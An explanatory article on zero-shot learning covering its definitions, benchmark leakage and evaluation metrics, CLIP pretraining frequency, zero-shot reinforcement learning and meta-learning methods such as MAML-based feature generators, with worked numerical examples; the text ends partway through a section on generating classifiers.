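# Zero-shot learning through meta-learning and learned world models

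## What counts as a category never seen in training

Zero-shot learning is a machine learning problem in which a model has to handle a category it has had no examples of. The usual illustration is an image classifier, a program that names what is in a photograph, trained on horses, tigers and many other animals but no zebras. The classifier then gets a photograph of a zebra and a description saying that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes. If it has learned to recognize horse shapes and stripes, it has a fair chance of choosing the right name.

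Agents, which are programs that act and then observe the results, can also face tasks whose rules they haven't been told. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to test how agents handle unfamiliar tasks. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, its progress through the levels, and the inputs it may use. It isn't told what the shapes stand for, what the inputs do or how a level ends. In the game FT09, the example used in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), small patterned tiles determine which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ. The player has to discover this by experimenting.

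The zebra is a new class because the training data had no photographs of zebras. The inputs are still photographs, and the task is still to name the animal. If Y_train is the set of classes with training examples and Y_test is the set of classes that appear at test time, the two sets have no classes in common.

A task can be new even when its inputs are familiar. For example, a language model trained on a large amount of English may be told to sort sentences by a rule that was not used in training, or a robot trained in a particular kitchen may be told to fetch something there that it has never had to fetch.

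A new environment is one that responds differently to actions or has a different layout or look. Beck (2025), in *Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot cook in a stranger's kitchen, where the appliances differ and the pots may be behind any cabinet door.

These kinds of novelty often occur together. An ARC-AGI-3 game is a new environment, because the player does not know what its inputs do, and also a new task, because the player does not know what counts as winning. Success in "new environments" can mean different things, depending on what changed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists 55 environments suitable for testing zero-shot generalisation. The starting situation varied in 76% of them and the appearance in 53%, but the goal varied in only 36% and the way the world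 responds to actions in 35%. Much of the evidence therefore concerns new layouts and appearances.

### Zero, one or a few examples

A model stores what it learned in training as weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Its context is the input it receives at run time, such as instructions, examples or past observations. A "shot" is an example of the new category, and the standard definitions for language models count the examples in the context.

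*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3, defines the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings. In the zero-shot setting, the model gets only an instruction in plain language. In the one-shot setting it also gets one worked demonstration, and in the few-shot setting it gets as many as fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100. The weights stay fixed in all three settings, whereas fine-tuning continues to train them, usually on thousands of labelled examples or more. Outside language models, the terms one-shot and few-shot learning also cover methods that do train on the one or few examples available.

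GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. Most of the information required was already in its weights. Demonstrations help partly by showing the format of the answer. Brown and colleagues point out that even a person asked for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash might not know what to produce. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that zero-shot prompting involves no learning in the traditional sense, so the name is a little misleading.

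The term "zero-shot" is also misleading in a more serious way, because researchers use it for two different conditions. Under the strict condition, the model gets no examples of the category in training or in its context. The weaker condition rules out only examples in training, so a model that gets five labelled pictures of a new animal at run time meets only this condition. Brown and colleagues criticised this ambiguity, noting that "zero-shot transfer" had come to mean that nobody updated the weights, even when the prompt contained demonstrations.

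"No example in training" can also be ambiguous. Bergmann (2024), in *What is zero-shot learning?*, notes that the usual definition rules out only labelled examples, so the category may still appear unlabelled in the training data. For example, a language model's training data very probably includes text about zebras. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task afresh from its context or recognises one from its training, and the answer depends partly on how carefully a tester picks the unseen categories.

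### Zero-shot in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a cycle in which the agent views the state (current situation) of the environment and selects an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that reflects how useful the action was. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Training looks for a policy that maximizes total reward. Future rewards are often multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 now. A trial is a single run in an environment.

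In this field a "shot" is often a practice trial. For Beck, the number of shots is the number of trials an agent gets in a new environment before its rewards start to count, so zero-shot means that rewards count from the first step. The robot cook may still learn a good deal along the way, since after it has opened two wrong cabinets, its context contains two useful observations. Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot in nearly the same way. They forbid any training in the test environments and any data from them beforehand, but they let a policy with a memory adapt during the one trial on which it is scored. Both usages fall under the weaker condition.

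Other researchers use "zero-shot reinforcement learning" more narrowly. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) use it for an agent that, after a training phase without rewards, can immediately solve any task in a given environment with no further learning or planning. Here the environment is familiar and only the task is new. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) also explicitly assumes that the agent receives the full reward function at test time, so it never has to work out the goal, unlike a player of FT09.

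Suppose a corridor has rooms A, B and C, one step apart, and an agent starts in A. During training it learns three behaviours and, for each one, stores the discounted number of steps it would spend in each room, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Researchers call these numbers a successor representation.

| Behaviour | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to B and stay | 1 | 9 | 0 |
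| Go to C and stay | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

The agent is then given a task it has never trained on, which awards one point for every step spent in B. To value each behaviour, it multiplies the stored number for each room by the reward there and adds the results. This gives 0, 9 and 0.9, so the agent goes to B and stays, without having practised the task or simulated any steps.

But it did compare three totals, and with a million stored behaviours it would have to compare a million. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, regard a method as unambiguously zero-shot only if the computation needed to find the policy does not grow with the number of behaviours. They admit that it is unclear when a search over stored behaviours stops being zero-shot. They exclude planning with a learned simulator because a planner can put together behaviours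 that the agent had not stored. Kirk and colleagues do not restrict the method, so they can count a planning agent as zero-shot when Di Ventura and colleagues would not.

The following sections cover both the strict and the weaker condition. In them, "zero-shot" alone means the strict condition, with planning allowed, and we note when a result relies on examples or observations in the context.

### Where the information comes from

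Even under the strict condition, the model needs some information to do better than chance. Suppose a game has two buttons, one that opens a door and one that does nothing. The two arrangements are equally likely, and no feature of the buttons hints at which is which. An agent that presses the left button first with probability q opens the door on that press with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. The result doesn't depend on q, so no policy can improve the agent's chance on the first press, however much it has trained on other games.

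A written rule, "the left button opens the door", raises the chance to 1. Such a rule is side information, meaning anything that stands in for examples of the unseen category, such as a sentence, a list of attributes or a picture of the goal. Without the rule, the agent can still use its context. If the first press does nothing, the second is certain to work, though the agent has used a press to find this out. Training may also have supplied a regularity. If the button nearer the door was correct in nine out of ten earlier games, and the new game comes from the same source, pressing the nearer button works nine times in ten. If the new game's designer instead makes the farther button correct nine times in ten, the same habit works one time in ten.

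That last possibility is the weak point of every method that relies on shared regularities. Kirk and colleagues observe that it is easy to design collections of environments in which success on the unseen ones is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them. They suspect that a version of the "no free lunch" theorem applies, so that a method that generalises better in some settings may do worse in others. An assumption about how new cases resemble old ones makes a particular problem solvable, and Kirk and colleagues complain that authors often leave this assumption unstated.

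Side information depends on such regularities too. "A horse with stripes" doesn't help a classifier that never learned what stripes look like. The quality of the side information also matters. In *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (2009), Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues tried to tell from a brain scan which of two words a person was thinking about, after leaving both words out of training. They described each word either by people's answers to 218 questions, such as whether one can hold the object, or by how often the word occurs together with 5,000 common words. Averaged over nine participants, the method chose correctly 80.9% of the time with the answers and 69.7% with the word counts, where guessing would give 50%. The scans and the learning method were the same, so the difference comes from the descriptions.

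The games in ARC-AGI-3 assume some prior knowledge, even though they come without instructions, letters or cultural symbols. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation lists what is assumed: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The first level of each game is deliberately easy so that players can learn the basic interaction. Players have to learn the rest from their own actions, which puts these games under the weaker condition.

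### Two ways to prepare a model

Meta-learning prepares a model by training it on many tasks. It builds on ordinary training, which repeats one small operation. Developers choose a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get worse, and calculate how it changes with each weight. They then take a gradient step, moving every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, w = 2, and the right answer for the input 1 is 5. With squared error, the loss is (2 − 5)² = 9 and its slope is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6. A step of size 0.1 moves the weight to 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.6, and the loss falls to 5.76.

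In meta-learning, each training episode simulates the arrival of a new task. The model adapts to the task, and the loss measures how well it then performs, so training improves the model's ability to adapt. The model may adapt by taking a few more gradient steps, or it may keep its weights fixed and use the context, as a language model does when it picks up a pattern from demonstrations (in effect a rough Bayesian update). If the context contains a description and no examples, the same training prepares the model for the strict zero-shot condition.

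Meta-learning is attractive for agents because it lets them adapt quickly when they meet a new task. Beck cites a system that mastered 57 Atari games but required 90 billion frames, or about 48 years of play at normal speed. A robot in someone's kitchen cannot practise that long. But meta-learning needs much more data up front than ordinary training, so it makes sense mainly where simulated tasks are easy to produce or adaptation is frequent. A model may also become good only at adapting to tasks like the ones it trained on.

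The other approach gives the agent a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. The agent can try a sequence of actions in the simulator before taking any of them, and the resulting sequence of predicted states is called an imagined rollout. Suppose the kitchen robot loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching a pot. The simulator predicts that one route reaches the pot in three steps and another in six, for totals of 7 and 4, so the robot takes the shorter route. If it later has to fetch a kettle, it can use the same simulator to score routes to the kettle without new training, as long as the kitchen works as before. In a new kitchen, the accuracy of the predictions depends on how closely that kitchen resembles the old ones. If the robot finds a locked door on the short route after three steps, it has lost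 3 points instead of gaining the predicted 7.

### Early work

The idea of learning from a description alone is older than the term "zero-shot learning". In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) defined a problem in which a model must generalise to classes or tasks using only their descriptions, with no training data. They tested it on two character-recognition problems and a ranking problem in drug discovery. They also imagined an agent that is given a specification of a learning problem before trying to solve it, which is close to how people now prompt language models.

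A year later Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) applied the approach to photographs in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*. They assembled more than 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and paired them with an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each kind. A system could learn the attributes from some animals and then recognise others from their rows in the table, without further training. Palatucci and colleagues introduced the term "zero-shot learning" in a paper the same year, adapting it from "one-shot learning".

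The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber did early work on both routes for agents. Beck traces work on learning to reinforcement-learn back to a 1987 publication by Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber's 1990 technical report *Making the World Differentiable* described two neural networks, one that chose actions and one that learned to predict their consequences, so that errors in the predicted outcome could be used to correct the network that chose the actions.

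## Choosing the unseen categories and scoring the result

Lampert and colleagues assembled a set of animal photographs that became one of the most widely used tests of zero-shot learning. The test uses 40 of the 50 kinds of animal for training and the other 10 for testing, so those 10 ought to be unseen.

### Keeping the test classes out of training

In practice, most of the 10 test animals often weren't unseen. Researchers commonly passed each photograph through a neural network that others had already trained, and used the network's internal numbers, called features, as the input to their own method. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) examined a common choice, ResNet-101, which had learned to classify the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet-1K photograph collection. Those classes include six of the 10: the chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus.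 The network had trained on labelled pictures of these animals, which helped any zero-shot method that used its features.

Xian and colleagues found the same problem in three other datasets and chose new test classes that ImageNet-1K does not contain. The table gives the accuracy of one method, ALE, which learns to score how well a photograph fits a list of attributes.

| Dataset | Test classes | Old test classes found in ImageNet-1K | ALE, old test classes | ALE, new test classes |
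|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (AWA1) | 10 | 6 | 78.6% | 59.9% |
| Objects and animals (aPY) | 12 | 7 | 30.9% | 39.7% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 72 | 6 | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Birds (CUB) | 50 | 1 | 53.2% | 54.9% |

The leak also distorted comparisons between methods. SAE ranked first of 13 methods on the old animal test, with 80.6%, but ninth on the new one, with 53.0%.

The leak may not explain all of the fall, because the new test animals may also be harder to tell apart. On aPY, most methods did better after the change, even though more than half the test classes had leaked. But Xian and colleagues found that every method was more accurate on the leaked classes than on the others. The bird and scene scores, where few classes had leaked, hardly changed. Any borrowed component can cause a leak. One team scored 62.8% on scenes using features from a network trained on a collection of places that included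 test classes, and the same method scored 59.1% with ImageNet features.

The test classes can also influence a model through tuning. Most methods have settings that the developer picks by trial, such as how strongly to penalise large weights, and the developer may keep whichever setting scores best on the test classes. To avoid this, Xian and colleagues set aside some of the training classes for tuning. In the animal dataset, that leaves 27 classes for training, 13 for tuning and 10 for the final test.

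Some methods, called transductive, train on unlabelled photographs of the test classes. When Xian and colleagues reran a method called GFZSL on the old animal test, it reached 80.4% without such photographs and 94.9% with them. Both results count as zero-shot under the usual definition, but they should be ranked separately.

Scores can mislead even when the split is clean. Two methods had reported results on scenes using 10 test classes instead of the standard 72, and one of them scored 74.5% on the 10 classes but 54.5% on all 72. Averaging over pictures can also overstate a method's accuracy when some classes have many more pictures than others. If a test has 900 horses and 100 moles, and a system names every horse correctly but only 20 moles, it gets 92% of the pictures right. Its average accuracy across the two classes is only 60%. Xian and colleagues recommend averaging by class, since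 rare classes are a large part of the reason for zero-shot learning.

### Letting seen and unseen classes compete

In the tests described so far, every photograph shows an unseen class, and the system chooses only among those classes. Few real uses are like that. A camera in a nature reserve will photograph horses more often than zebras, and nobody will mark which pictures show an animal from the training data. The generalized zero-shot test includes pictures of both seen and unseen classes and lets the system answer with any class.

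Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, tried this on the animals. One of the best methods of the time, SynC, named 73.4% of the unseen animals correctly when it had only the 10 unseen names to choose from. With all 50 names available, it got 0.4%, because it gave nearly every photograph of an unseen animal the name of a seen one. Its accuracy on the 40 seen animals stayed at 81.0%.

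The cause is that a classifier for a seen class has never had a picture of an unseen class as a counterexample. A classifier for horses has learned to give low scores to tigers and cows, but nothing has taught it to give a low score to a zebra. Chao and colleagues' remedy, which they call calibrated stacking, is to subtract a fixed amount γ from the score of every seen class before picking the highest:

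chosen class = the class c with the largest f_c(x) − γ · [c is a seen class]

f_c(x) is the score of class c for picture x, and the bracket equals 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. If a zebra photograph scores 0.9 for "horse" and 0.7 for "zebra", the uncorrected system predicts "horse". With γ = 0.3, the horse score drops to 0.6 and the system predicts "zebra". But a photograph of an unusual horse might score 0.9 for "horse" and 0.65 for "zebra", and the same correction would make the system wrongly predict "zebra". Raising γ shifts predictions from seen classes to unseen ones.

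Each value of γ gives a pair of accuracies, one on seen and one on unseen classes. Chao and colleagues plot these pairs as a curve and report the area under it, which is at most 1. On the animal dataset, SynC with calibration scored 0.583. A more complex approach, which first predicts whether a picture shows an unseen class and then applies the matching set of classifiers, scored 0.424 at best.

Xian and colleagues instead combine the two accuracies into a single number, the harmonic mean:

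H = 2 × (seen accuracy) × (unseen accuracy) / (seen accuracy + unseen accuracy)

For a system with 80% accuracy on seen classes and 20% on unseen ones, the harmonic mean is H = 2 × 80 × 20 / (80 + 20) = 32%. The plain average is 50%, the same as for a system that gets 50% on both, although the first system fails on four out of five unseen pictures. If the unseen accuracy is zero, H is zero too, however accurate the system is on seen classes. On the new animal split, ALE got 76.1% on seen animals and 16.8% on unseen ones, for a harmonic mean of 27.5%. The 59.9% in the table above comes from the same method on the same unseen animals, but with only the unseen classes as possible answers.

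The harmonic mean is computed at a single setting of γ, so two teams that choose different settings can report different values for the same method. The area under the curve avoids this by covering a range of settings, but nobody would use most of them. With either metric, a developer who picks γ from the test results has again tuned on the test classes.

A zero-shot score is easier to judge beside the score that full training data would give. Chao and colleagues compared SynC with ordinary classifiers on a test with 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen ImageNet classes. The ordinary classifiers, trained on labelled pictures of all 2,000 classes, reached an area of 0.35. SynC, which knew the unseen classes only through numerical summaries of how people use the class names in text, reached 0.04. The test was hard even with full training data, but SynC scored far below what was achievable.

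Generalized testing has since become routine. Guo, Rao and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *On the Element-Wise Representation and Reasoning in Zero-Shot Image Recognition*, that most recent studies of unseen object classes include both kinds of test. They describe a similar choice for new combinations, such as a sliced apple when training had only sliced bread and whole apples. In the easier version, the tester rules out some combinations in advance, while in the harder version every pairing of a state with an object is a possible answer, including absurd ones.

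### Models trained on the web

Choosing unseen categories requires knowing which classes are in the training data, which is difficult for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web pages. The best-studied case is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned web images to judge how well a picture matches a text. To classify a photograph, the user writes "a photo of a zebra", "a photo of a horse" and so on, and picks the phrase that CLIP rates as the best match. People call this zero-shot because CLIP was not trained on the test being used, but its training data may contain thousands of captioned pictures of zebras.

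Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much this matters. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 common tests, mostly names of objects, and counted how often each one occurs in five public training collections of between 3 million and 400 million captioned images. They searched the captions for each concept's name, ran an image-tagging program over the pictures, and counted only the items that both methods found. They required both because captions are unreliable. In 5% to 36% of the items, depending on the collection, the caption and the picture had no concept in common. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

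Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count, so each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of percentage points. If a concept with 100 examples gets 30% and one with 1,000 gets 40%, then on this trend a concept with 10,000 would get 50% and one with 100,000 would get 60%. The relationship held for models trained on a set of 200 million images after the 50 million most similar to the tests were removed, and for models trained only on artificial images and captions.

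These are correlations, and rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons, such as requiring finer distinctions. Telling a tropical kingbird from its relatives is harder than telling a dog from a car. The trend also doesn't cover concepts absent from the training data, since a logarithmic scale cannot show a count of zero. Still, it is strong evidence that most "zero-shot" scores of such models measure how well they learned things in their training data. Udandarao and colleagues also collected 130,000 pictures of the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake, into a test called Let It Wag!, on which all 40 CLIP models they tried did worse than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap narrowed for the larger models.

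Later work has asked whether a model can at least handle new combinations of familiar things. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on photographs whose objects had each appeared in the training data, but never all in the same image. When asked to find a photograph from its caption, the models ranked the right one in their top ten about as often as they did for familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' frequencies in the training data predicted the success rate. For a picture of one object with 10,000 training examples and another with 100, that mean is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000. Raising it to about 3,160 takes 900 more pictures of the rare object or 90,000 more of the common one.

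*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) is less encouraging. It used artificial pictures of an ImageNet object with an accessory, and compared accuracy with how much more often the two words occur together in the training captions than chance would predict. The correlation was 0.97, and accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for pairs that often occur together than for pairs that rarely do. The difference in tasks probably explains part of the disagreement, since ranking the right photograph in the top ten is easier than naming the object in an odd picture. It seems that CLIP can handle combinations it has never seen, but recognises an object less reliably when it appears with an unlikely one.

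The alternative to counting is to remove a concept and train again, which is expensive and hard to do completely. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) used text and image filters to delete training items that named the concept or probably showed it. For two of the concepts, the image filter still missed some pictures, and less direct leaks may remain, according to the paper. The system also contained a language model that had been trained earlier and still knew the concepts when questioned separately. *Prompt the Unseen* (2025) withheld labels while training the layer that connects an image model to a language model, and the combined system still did fairly well on those labels. The results suggest that this ability may have come from pretraining, in which case only the connecting layer had not seen the labels.

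Another approach is to test what each model can recognise, whatever was in its training data. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) assembled 30,752 pictures of 560 unusual concepts and tested 37 models that, like CLIP, score how well a picture matches a text. They count a concept as recognised if the model's score for the right phrase exceeds a threshold, set for each model so that only about 5% of ordinary pictures, such as handwritten digits and pets, exceed it for any of the phrases. The best model recognised 79.8% of the pictures, and 59.6% in a harder subset of 14,285. Newer models were not reliably better. On the harder subset, the average was 48.4% for models from 2022, 41.1% for 2023 and 52.4% for 2025.

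These numbers are weak evidence about zero-shot learning in the strict sense, because a model may fail on a concept that it trained on and succeed on one that it didn't. The harder subset may also contain mislabeled pictures, because it consists of those that an older CLIP model matched poorly with their assigned concept.

### Degrees of novelty for agents

An unseen environment can differ from the training environments by a little or a lot. Kirk and colleagues describe the difference with environment parameters, which are fixed properties such as gravity or layout. In their example, an agent trains in simulations where either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1.

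| Kind of test | Friction and gravity in the test | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.7 and 1 | Within the trained ranges |
| New combination | 0.5 and 0.5 | Both values occurred, but never together |
| Extrapolation | 1.1 and 1.5 | Both values are outside anything trained on |

Interpolation is usually the easiest and extrapolation the hardest. The difficulty also depends on whether the values have an order. An agent might extend a trend it has learned to new friction values, because they are ordered, but types of object have no order, and an agent cannot infer what a new type will do from its experience with keys and doors. Kirk and colleagues rank this last case as the hardest, and see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to succeed in tests that involve extrapolation. Methods need some extra source of knowledge for those tests, such as experience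 from related environments or the ability to adapt during the trial.

The spread of the training data also matters. An agent trained only on low friction with normal gravity has no chance to learn that the two can change together. Varying both at once in training, even over a modest range, makes new combinations easier to handle.

Many popular tests can't separate these cases. In OpenAI's Procgen games, a program generates each level from a random number. The standard procedure trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range of levels. The researcher controls how many levels the agent trains on but not how the test levels differ from them, so a low score doesn't show which kind of novelty the agent failed on. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that generate some details at random and let the researcher set the important properties directly.

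The generalisation gap is the average reward in training minus the average reward in testing. An agent that gets 90 in training and 60 in testing has a gap of 30. Another that gets 40 and 38 has a gap of only 2 but does worse in the new environments, and an agent that acts at random will usually have a gap of about zero. Because a small gap can hide poor performance, the gap is useful only alongside the test score.

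A fair test also requires stating what the agent can observe. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example much like the two-button game, in which a hidden parameter determines which of two actions earns the reward. Comparing an agent that can read the parameter with one that can't would not measure how well either had learned. Biedenkapp also judges that agents still often fail in settings only slightly different from their training settings, so the milder tests remain worth running.

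### Games with new rules

Changing friction or rearranging a level leaves the rules the same. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that tests should go further and use games whose rules, object properties or goals are hidden at the start or change during play. The player has to work them out by experimenting, as in ARC-AGI-3, one of their examples.

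They set three requirements for the games. Each game's structure must be new, so that neither a familiar strategy nor an online walkthrough solves it. Ordinary people must be able to learn it quickly, which provides a standard of comparison and excludes arbitrary puzzles. The games must also vary, both in what the player must understand (physical objects in one game, other players' intentions in another) and in how the player can learn, for example by exploring, from instructions or by watching a character.

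A public game does not stay new, because people write about it and developers train models on it. Ying and colleagues therefore want a process that keeps producing games, for instance by changing the rules or goals of existing ones or by having a language model propose new mechanics, with people checking that the results are playable. But a variant of tic-tac-toe is only partly new. A system trained on a lot of text about board games starts with an advantage, and nobody has a precise measure of how large it is.

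The score should reflect how quickly the player learns. If a person passes a level after 30 actions and an agent after 300, both get the same pass rate. Ying and colleagues suggest measuring performance after a fixed number of attempts, or counting the attempts an agent needs to reach the average human level.

An agent can succeed at a task without understanding its environment. AutumnBench, a collection of small grid worlds, tests understanding more directly. The agent first explores without a goal, then answers questions about what it found. In one world, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink, and an agent that has discovered this can pick out a frame in which the balloon moves the wrong way.

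Ying and colleagues believe that fast adaptation depends on building a model of the new environment, and support this mainly with research on how people learn. They accept that an agent might adapt well without one, by matching patterns across very varied training data, and leave the question open. Their efficiency scoring works in either case.

### Checking a zero-shot claim

The following questions catch most of the problems above.

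- Is the new thing a class, a task or an environment? For an environment, which properties changed, and did they go outside the training range?
- What did every part of the system train on, including borrowed image features and language models? If the answer is "the web", has anyone searched both the text and the images for the test categories?
- Did the developers choose their settings, including any calibration, on categories separate from the test?
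- Did the model receive unlabelled examples, demonstrations or observations of the new category, and do the methods it is compared with receive the same?
- How many answers could the model choose from, and did they include the seen classes? If so, what are the separate accuracies on seen and unseen classes?
- What would guessing score, and what would a person or a fully trained model score?
- If an agent learned during the test, how many actions did it take, and how many does a person need?

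## Training a model on classes known only by a description

Meta-learning trains a classifier to recognise classes from their descriptions alone. In each training episode, the developer treats some of the seen classes as unseen, gives the classifier only their descriptions, and adjusts its weights according to how well it recognises them. Ordinary training scores a classifier only on classes it has pictures of, so it never measures this ability.

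### Matching a photograph to a description

Suppose a network has learned to rate how striped, horse-shaped and cat-shaped an animal is, each from 0 to 1, using photographs of horses, tigers and other animals, but no zebras. It rates a new photograph 0.8 for stripes, 0.9 for horse shape and 0.1 for cat shape. The system then picks the class whose description has the smallest sum of squared differences from these ratings. For the zebra, described as 1, 1 and 0, the sum is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.06.

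| Class | Striped | Horse-shaped | Cat-shaped | Distance, first photo | Distance, second photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Tiger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.66 | 1.98 |
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

In the second photograph, dust hides most of the stripes. The estimate for stripes falls to 0.4 and the system answers "horse".

The network can make the same mistake on a clean zebra. None of the horse-shaped animals in its training pictures had stripes, so it may have learned to give a low stripe score to anything with hooves, and ordinary training would not penalise that habit. The developer can discourage it by setting the tigers aside, training on the other animals, and then scoring the model on tigers. A model that ties each attribute to particular animals will do badly on this test, and correcting its errors pushes it away from the habit.

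### Practising on classes set aside

In *A Meta-Learning Framework for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2019), Verma, Brahma and Rai used a generator that produces artificial image features from a class's attributes, so that a class without pictures can still have training examples. Such a generator normally trains only on classes that have real pictures, and its output for other classes tends to be worse. To prepare it for those classes, they adapted model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017 for learning from a few examples.

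MAML trains a model's initial weights so that the model can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. In each episode, an inner step uses a few labelled examples of some classes to make a trial change to the weights. An outer step tests the trial weights on other examples of the same classes, then changes the original weights so that the inner step would have produced better trial weights.

Verma and colleagues' system has three networks. The generator G produces image features from the attributes a and random noise z. The discriminator D scores how realistic image features are for those attributes, and the classifier C predicts the class of the generated features. Training increases the discriminator's objective, L_D, which is its average score for real features minus its average score for generated ones. The loss for the generator and classifier, L_G, falls when the discriminator scores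 the generated features highly and the classifier predicts their class correctly. Training goes as follows, where θ_D denotes the discriminator's weights and θ_G those of the other two networks.

1. Draw a batch of episodes from the seen classes. In each one, form two groups that have no class in common, with a few examples per class.
2. Take the inner step on the first group, summing over the batch:

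   θ′_D = θ_D + η₁ ∇ Σ L_D(θ_D, first group)

   θ′_G = θ_G − η₂ ∇ Σ L_G(θ_G, first group)

3. Take the outer step. Score the trial weights θ′ on the second group, but update the original weights:

   θ_D ← θ_D + β₁ ∇ Σ L_D(θ′_D, second group)

   θ_G ← θ_G − β₂ ∇ Σ L_G(θ′_G, second group)

4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until training ends.
5. For each truly unseen class, feed its attributes to the generator with many different draws of noise. This gives a set of labelled artificial examples.
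6. Train an ordinary classifier on those examples and use it on real photographs.

Here η₁, η₂, β₁ and β₂ are step sizes, and ∇ is the slope with respect to the original weights. As an example, a toy generator multiplies an attribute by its single weight, θ = 2. If the first group holds a class with attribute 1 and real feature 5, the inner step is the same as the gradient step in the earlier single-weight example, and gives a trial weight of θ′ = 2.6. The second group holds a class with attribute 2 and real feature 8. The trial weight produces 5.2, for a squared error of 7.84. Because θ′ = 0.8θ + 1, the slope with respect to the original weight is 2 × (5.2 − 8) × 2 × 0.8 = −8.96, and an outer step of size 0.1 moves θ from 2 to 2.896. The same inner step from this new weight would give a squared error of 1.87 on the second class, down from 7.84.

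The main difference from MAML is that the two groups contain different classes. MAML also makes a separate trial change for each episode, while Verma and colleagues sum the inner step over the whole batch because this made training the generator more stable. They skip the inner step at test time, since an unseen class has no examples to compute it from.

That last change looks odd, because training rewards weights that work well after an inner step. For a small step of size η, however, the loss on the second group is approximately

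L₂(θ′) ≈ L₂(θ) − η ∇L₂(θ) · ∇L₁(θ)

Lowering this quantity favours weights that do well on the second group before any step. It also favours weights for which the two slopes point the same way, so a step that helps with one group of classes also helps with the other. Both properties are useful for unseen classes. *Towards Zero-Shot Learning with Fewer Seen Class Examples* (Verma, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that meta-trained models often classify new classes well without adaptation, because their features are already suitable.

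Meta-learning raised the system's accuracy from 59.1% to 69.7% on unseen birds (CUB) and from 68.1% to 77.5% on unseen animals in AWA2, a newer set of photographs of the 50 kinds of animal in AWA1. Most of this gain came from the inner and outer steps themselves, rather than from putting different classes in the two groups. When Verma, Brahma and Rai used MAML's usual arrangement, with the same classes in both groups, accuracy was only 2.4 points lower on birds and 1.7 points lower on animals.

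The method did less well on scenes, scoring about 60% against 63.4% for the best earlier method. Its developers suspect the generator produced too little variety across that dataset's 717 classes. The method held up well when training pictures were scarce. With only ten pictures per seen class, its harmonic mean on AWA2 was 53.1%, compared with 48.0% for the best of three competing methods.

### Generating a classifier or a prototype

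A system can also skip the artificial examples and produce the classifier directly from the description. Li, Min and Fu (2019), in *Rethinking Zero-Shot Learning*, trained a small network f that turns a class's attributes into a list of classifier weights, one for each of the 2,048 image features. The probability that picture x shows class i is

p(i | x) = exp(σ cos(w_i, x)) / Σ_j exp(σ cos(w_j, x)), with w_i = f(a_i)

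Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, and σ is a learned scale. Each episode draws 32 seen classes with four pictures each and renumbers the classes from 1 to 32, so the network must build a new classifier from the 32 descriptions.

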